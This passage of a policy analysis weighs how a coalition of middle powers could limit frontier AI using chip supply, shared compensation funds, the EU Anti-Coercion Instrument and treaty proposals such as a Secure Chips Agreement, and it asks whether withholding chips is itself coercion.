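Members can also promise to help any member the supplier cuts off. In the earlier example of a country with 10,000 chips and fast-growing demand, a year without imports leaves it 4,500 chips short. Nine partners of the same size, still able to import, could cover the gap by giving it remote access to 500 chips each, less than 4% of what each would then have. After three years without imports, the country would need about 2,100 chips from each partner, or just under 8% of what each would have by then.

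The arrangement is much less effective if the supplier punishes several members at once. If it cut off five of the ten, the other five would have to give up almost a third of their chips after only one year. The US government could also extend its limits on remote access to cover the lending, or threaten the lenders as China threatened Continental.

Money is easier to share, and members could set up a fund to compensate countries punished for joining. If it covered 30% of the damage, the deterrent for the first member would drop from 2.1 to 1.47, and that country would join. Once all thirty countries had joined, membership would add only one percentage point to each one's risk of punishment, so the fund would rarely have to pay. However, a supplier can disguise punishment as an ordinary delay. The fund would therefore have to accept weak proof of motive, and some members would claim for shortages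 unrelated to the coalition.

The EU is preparing something similar. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* (Global Trade Policy Observatory, November 2026) reports that the Commission planned to present a solidarity mechanism in December for member states facing coercion or trade retaliation. Chen (2026), citing Bloomberg in *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China*, writes that the mechanism will need funding while governments are haggling over the EU's next long-term budget.

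A coalition also has to compete with what a superpower can offer. Chatham House describes a strategy in which a state commits fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access, preferential treatment and lower costs. A government that trusts the guarantee may prefer this deal to a share in an untested fund.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU adopted the Anti-Coercion Instrument in 2023 so that it could respond jointly to economic pressure on any member. China's treatment of Lithuania was the immediate reason, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*. The European Union regulation defines coercion as applying or threatening a measure that affects trade or investment, in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or abandon a particular act. The procedure has four steps:

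1. The Commission examines the foreign measure, normally within four months.
2. If the Commission finds coercion, the Council, where the member states vote, decides by qualified majority whether it agrees. This should normally take no more than ten weeks.
3. The Commission asks the other country to stop and offers talks.
4. If talks fail, the Commission can impose countermeasures with the backing of a committee of member states. It normally has up to six months to judge whether they are necessary.

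The countermeasures can include higher customs duties, import or export licences, and limits on services, investment or public contracts, according to IEU Monitoring (2023).

A threat to withhold chips from a member state that signed an AI treaty would fit the definition well. The regulation also covers omissions, so an unanswered licence application could qualify if the Commission could show why American officials had not replied. But the EU must consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and Washington would cite national security. The procedure is also slow. Countermeasures would come after about a year if each step took the full normal time, whereas the June order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days.

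The EU does not appear to have used the instrument. The German research institute SWP (2026) wrote in January that it never had. In November, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) were still asking in *Europe needs new trade tools* whether member states could agree to use it. Member states had an obvious opportunity in January, when President Trump threatened eight European countries with extra tariffs of 10% during a dispute over Greenland. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argued that merely triggering the instrument would show unity. Trump withdrew the threat without the EU triggering the instrument. Fear of European retaliation may have influenced him, but it is unclear how much.

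GTPO blames the Council vote for much of this hesitation. Governments must agree that coercion has occurred before anyone proposes a countermeasure, and they already worry about retaliation at that stage. GTPO counted 27 public episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest affected seven states, but a qualified majority needs at least 15. Twelve members appear in none of the episodes. In every case, the targeted countries would have needed votes from governments with less at stake, though the data don't show whether those governments would have helped. GTPO wants the Commission to decide whether coercion has occurred, while governments keep control over the response.

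FIIA's *The EU's geoeconomic gap* (2026) similarly blames differing interests and complex procedures, and recommends clarifying when the EU can activate its tools. France and Germany want a faster measure, according to the Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026). Even discussing stronger tools can provoke a reaction. China threatened to retaliate in November while the EU was considering a quick way to defend its market, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade "kill-switch"* (2026).

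An AI-limit coalition could avoid the voting problem if it included at least 15 EU members with 65% of the EU's population, because the targeted states could form the majority themselves. Coalition members outside the EU would have less protection. The regulation requires the Commission to work with outside countries that face similar coercion, but it does not commit the EU to retaliate on behalf of countries such as Norway or Kenya.

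Retaliation might also harm the EU. Restricting American cloud services would hurt American companies, but European hospitals and ministries use those services every day. Tariffs on unrelated American goods would avoid that problem, though European buyers would pay part of the cost.

Coalition members outside the EU could try to build a similar instrument into a wider trade agreement. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers in January to act together and described Canada's efforts to connect the EU with the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the United States left in 2017.

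Joint legal action would be less provocative. Asia Business Daily's *Is Middle Power Cooperation Possible?* argues that the United States could ignore one country's complaint at the World Trade Organization but would find it harder to ignore more than 20 at once. It accepts that joint efforts over tariffs have not yet produced results. Such cases also take years. Euronews (2026) reports that the EU and Lithuania dropped their case against China only in late 2025, when trade had resumed.

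### What other suppliers could withhold

A coalition that included chip suppliers could respond to a cut-off by withholding its own supplies. The Netherlands could stop ASML from sending new machines, parts or engineers to American factories, though the damage would be gradual because the installed machines would keep running for a while. South Korea could do damage sooner by withholding fast memory, which Nvidia needs to finish its best processors. Taiwan could do the most damage, because TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues, and probably only two or three factories can run the process behind most AI chips.

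Any of these steps would also hurt the coalition, because Nvidia would have fewer chips to sell to anyone. Members that wanted to slow frontier training might accept a shortage, but their own companies and public services would face it too, just as American developers would.

America's foreign direct product rule can stop these suppliers, such as a Taiwanese factory, from selling to a third country, but it does not oblige them to sell to Americans. If they refused, Washington could retaliate by withholding the American parts, tools and design software that foreign chipmakers depend on.

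Security ties are probably the stronger constraint. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands rely on American nuclear protection, and Taiwan relies on American weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) attributes their cooperation with American chip controls to alliance politics as well as shared concern about China. To protect a coalition from American pressure, these governments would have to turn the same controls against the United States, the ally they were trying to please. Taiwan might also be unable to join a treaty, because most countries do not recognise it as a state.

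Japan and the Netherlands could more believably threaten to relax their controls on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Their companies would gain sales, and Washington would lose controls it values highly. But carrying out the threat would work against the coalition's own goal of limiting AI, because China could then make more of the chips that the coalition wanted to restrict.

A coalition could put pressure on the United States without spreading AI chips by restricting mineral exports. Kazakhstan could halt its uranium exports, though it would lose a major customer. China's rare earths would give a coalition more leverage, but only if China supported the coalition.

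Large buyers have some leverage too. In October 2026, while the EU was preparing more trade restrictions, China agreed to limit its exports of hybrid cars to Europe and to make its rare-earth licences more predictable. Zurstrassen and Schaupp see the car agreement as an example of dialogue backed by credible leverage. The negotiations concerned trade, not a treaty, but they show that a big market can obtain promises about supply. For the longer term, Forethought advises middle powers to build factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, because powerful AI will make them more valuable.

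### Chips as a reward for accepting limits

A coalition that controlled the supply of chips could use access for the opposite purpose, selling chips only to countries that accepted limits on AI. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, calls his version a Secure Chips Agreement and bases it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards. To buy the best chips in large quantities, a country would have to regulate frontier training and satisfy an International AI Agency that it was following the agency's standards. A country that failed could qualify later by correcting the problem.

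Suppliers would first give every top-end chip an identity and record its owner in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Audits would follow, then security features in the chips, such as a way to check their location. Suppliers would refuse chips to countries outside the agency only in the last phase. Belfield argues that access to chips would keep its value as a reward because chips go out of date quickly, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long.

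Scher and colleagues would put every sale of chips and chipmaking equipment under a central technical body from the start. The body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need unanimous approval from an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. Otherwise, a country could join, build its own chip industry and then leave. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Notes to a version of the treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest that members could also ban these rentals and outsiders' access to AI models.

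The middle-power plan relies more on penalties, which members would increase together as an outsider's AI research became more dangerous.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | Treaty led by the US and China | Middle-power agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants it needs | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | The United States and China | States with 20% of world GDP and population |
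| What members accept | Regulation of frontier training, and chip tracking | A training cap, research limits and monitoring of most top-end chips | A similar system of limits, plus joint penalties against outsiders |
| What outsiders lose | Large purchases of the best chips | Chips and chipmaking equipment | AI hardware and software from members, and AI sales to them. Sanctions or an embargo could follow |

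### If the United States stays outside

The Secure Chips Agreement could hardly work without the United States, because the other four suppliers would have to put conditions on Nvidia's sales against the wishes of the country that does most to protect them. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state, but they accept that the political will does not yet exist. If the United States stayed out, their chip rules would have to work against the country that dominates the market.

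The middle-power agreement is meant to start without a superpower. As it grew, trade restrictions would make joining more attractive and staying outside more expensive. Eventually one superpower might join to gain an advantage over the other, which would then face isolation.

But the plan would also restrict imports of AI services from non-members. If the United States stayed out, the agreement itself could cut members off from American models. American threats to withdraw those models would then have little force, but only because members had already accepted much of the loss. A small state with no good substitute for American models would have a strong reason not to join.

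In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht sees no way the American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. He praises Conjecture and ControlAI for being honest about what success would take, which in his reading includes threatening to sabotage a former ally's digital infrastructure. Even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, according to the plan's own summary. The plan's threshold and joint penalties are therefore more convincing as protection for members than as a way to bring in the United States.

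### Whether conditional access is coercion too

A coalition that sells chips only to its members uses the same kind of pressure it fears from Washington. Suppose the country in the example would have a 5% chance of losing access inside the coalition and 60% outside. The deterrent becomes (0.05 − 0.6) × 7, or −3.85, so the country would join even if it thought membership itself would leave it worse off by 3.

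Offering chips as a reward for joining benefits countries that could never buy them, but countries that buy them freely today would lose them if they refused. Withholding chips to make an EU member state sign a treaty could count as coercion under the EU's definition, although the coalition could reply that it had a legitimate concern.

A coalition could more easily justify withholding access if it withheld only what the treaty was meant to control. Large clusters of chips can train dangerous models, so a country that wants such clusters can reasonably expect inspections. That argument would not justify cutting off an AI model that a hospital already uses, or imposing the economic sanctions that Scher and colleagues would allow against reluctant states. Belfield accepts that critics may think his agreement unfairly lets only some countries have a dangerous capability, and he expects large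 buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent it.

Members should also have some say over the rules. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, ordinary members can recommend amendments, but the Executive Council decides. Monitoring could let the council disable chips remotely if inspectors could not confirm how a country was using them. A state that left would have to surrender its large chip clusters or make them unusable during a twelve-month notice period. These rules make cheating harder, but they also remove the protection a country now gets from chips already on its own soil. A small state that joined to escape dependence on Washington could end up depending on both Washington and Beijing. The treaty could reduce that risk by giving ordinary members a vote on whether to withhold or disable chips and by keeping essential civilian services running during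 disputes, though the two powers might accept neither change.
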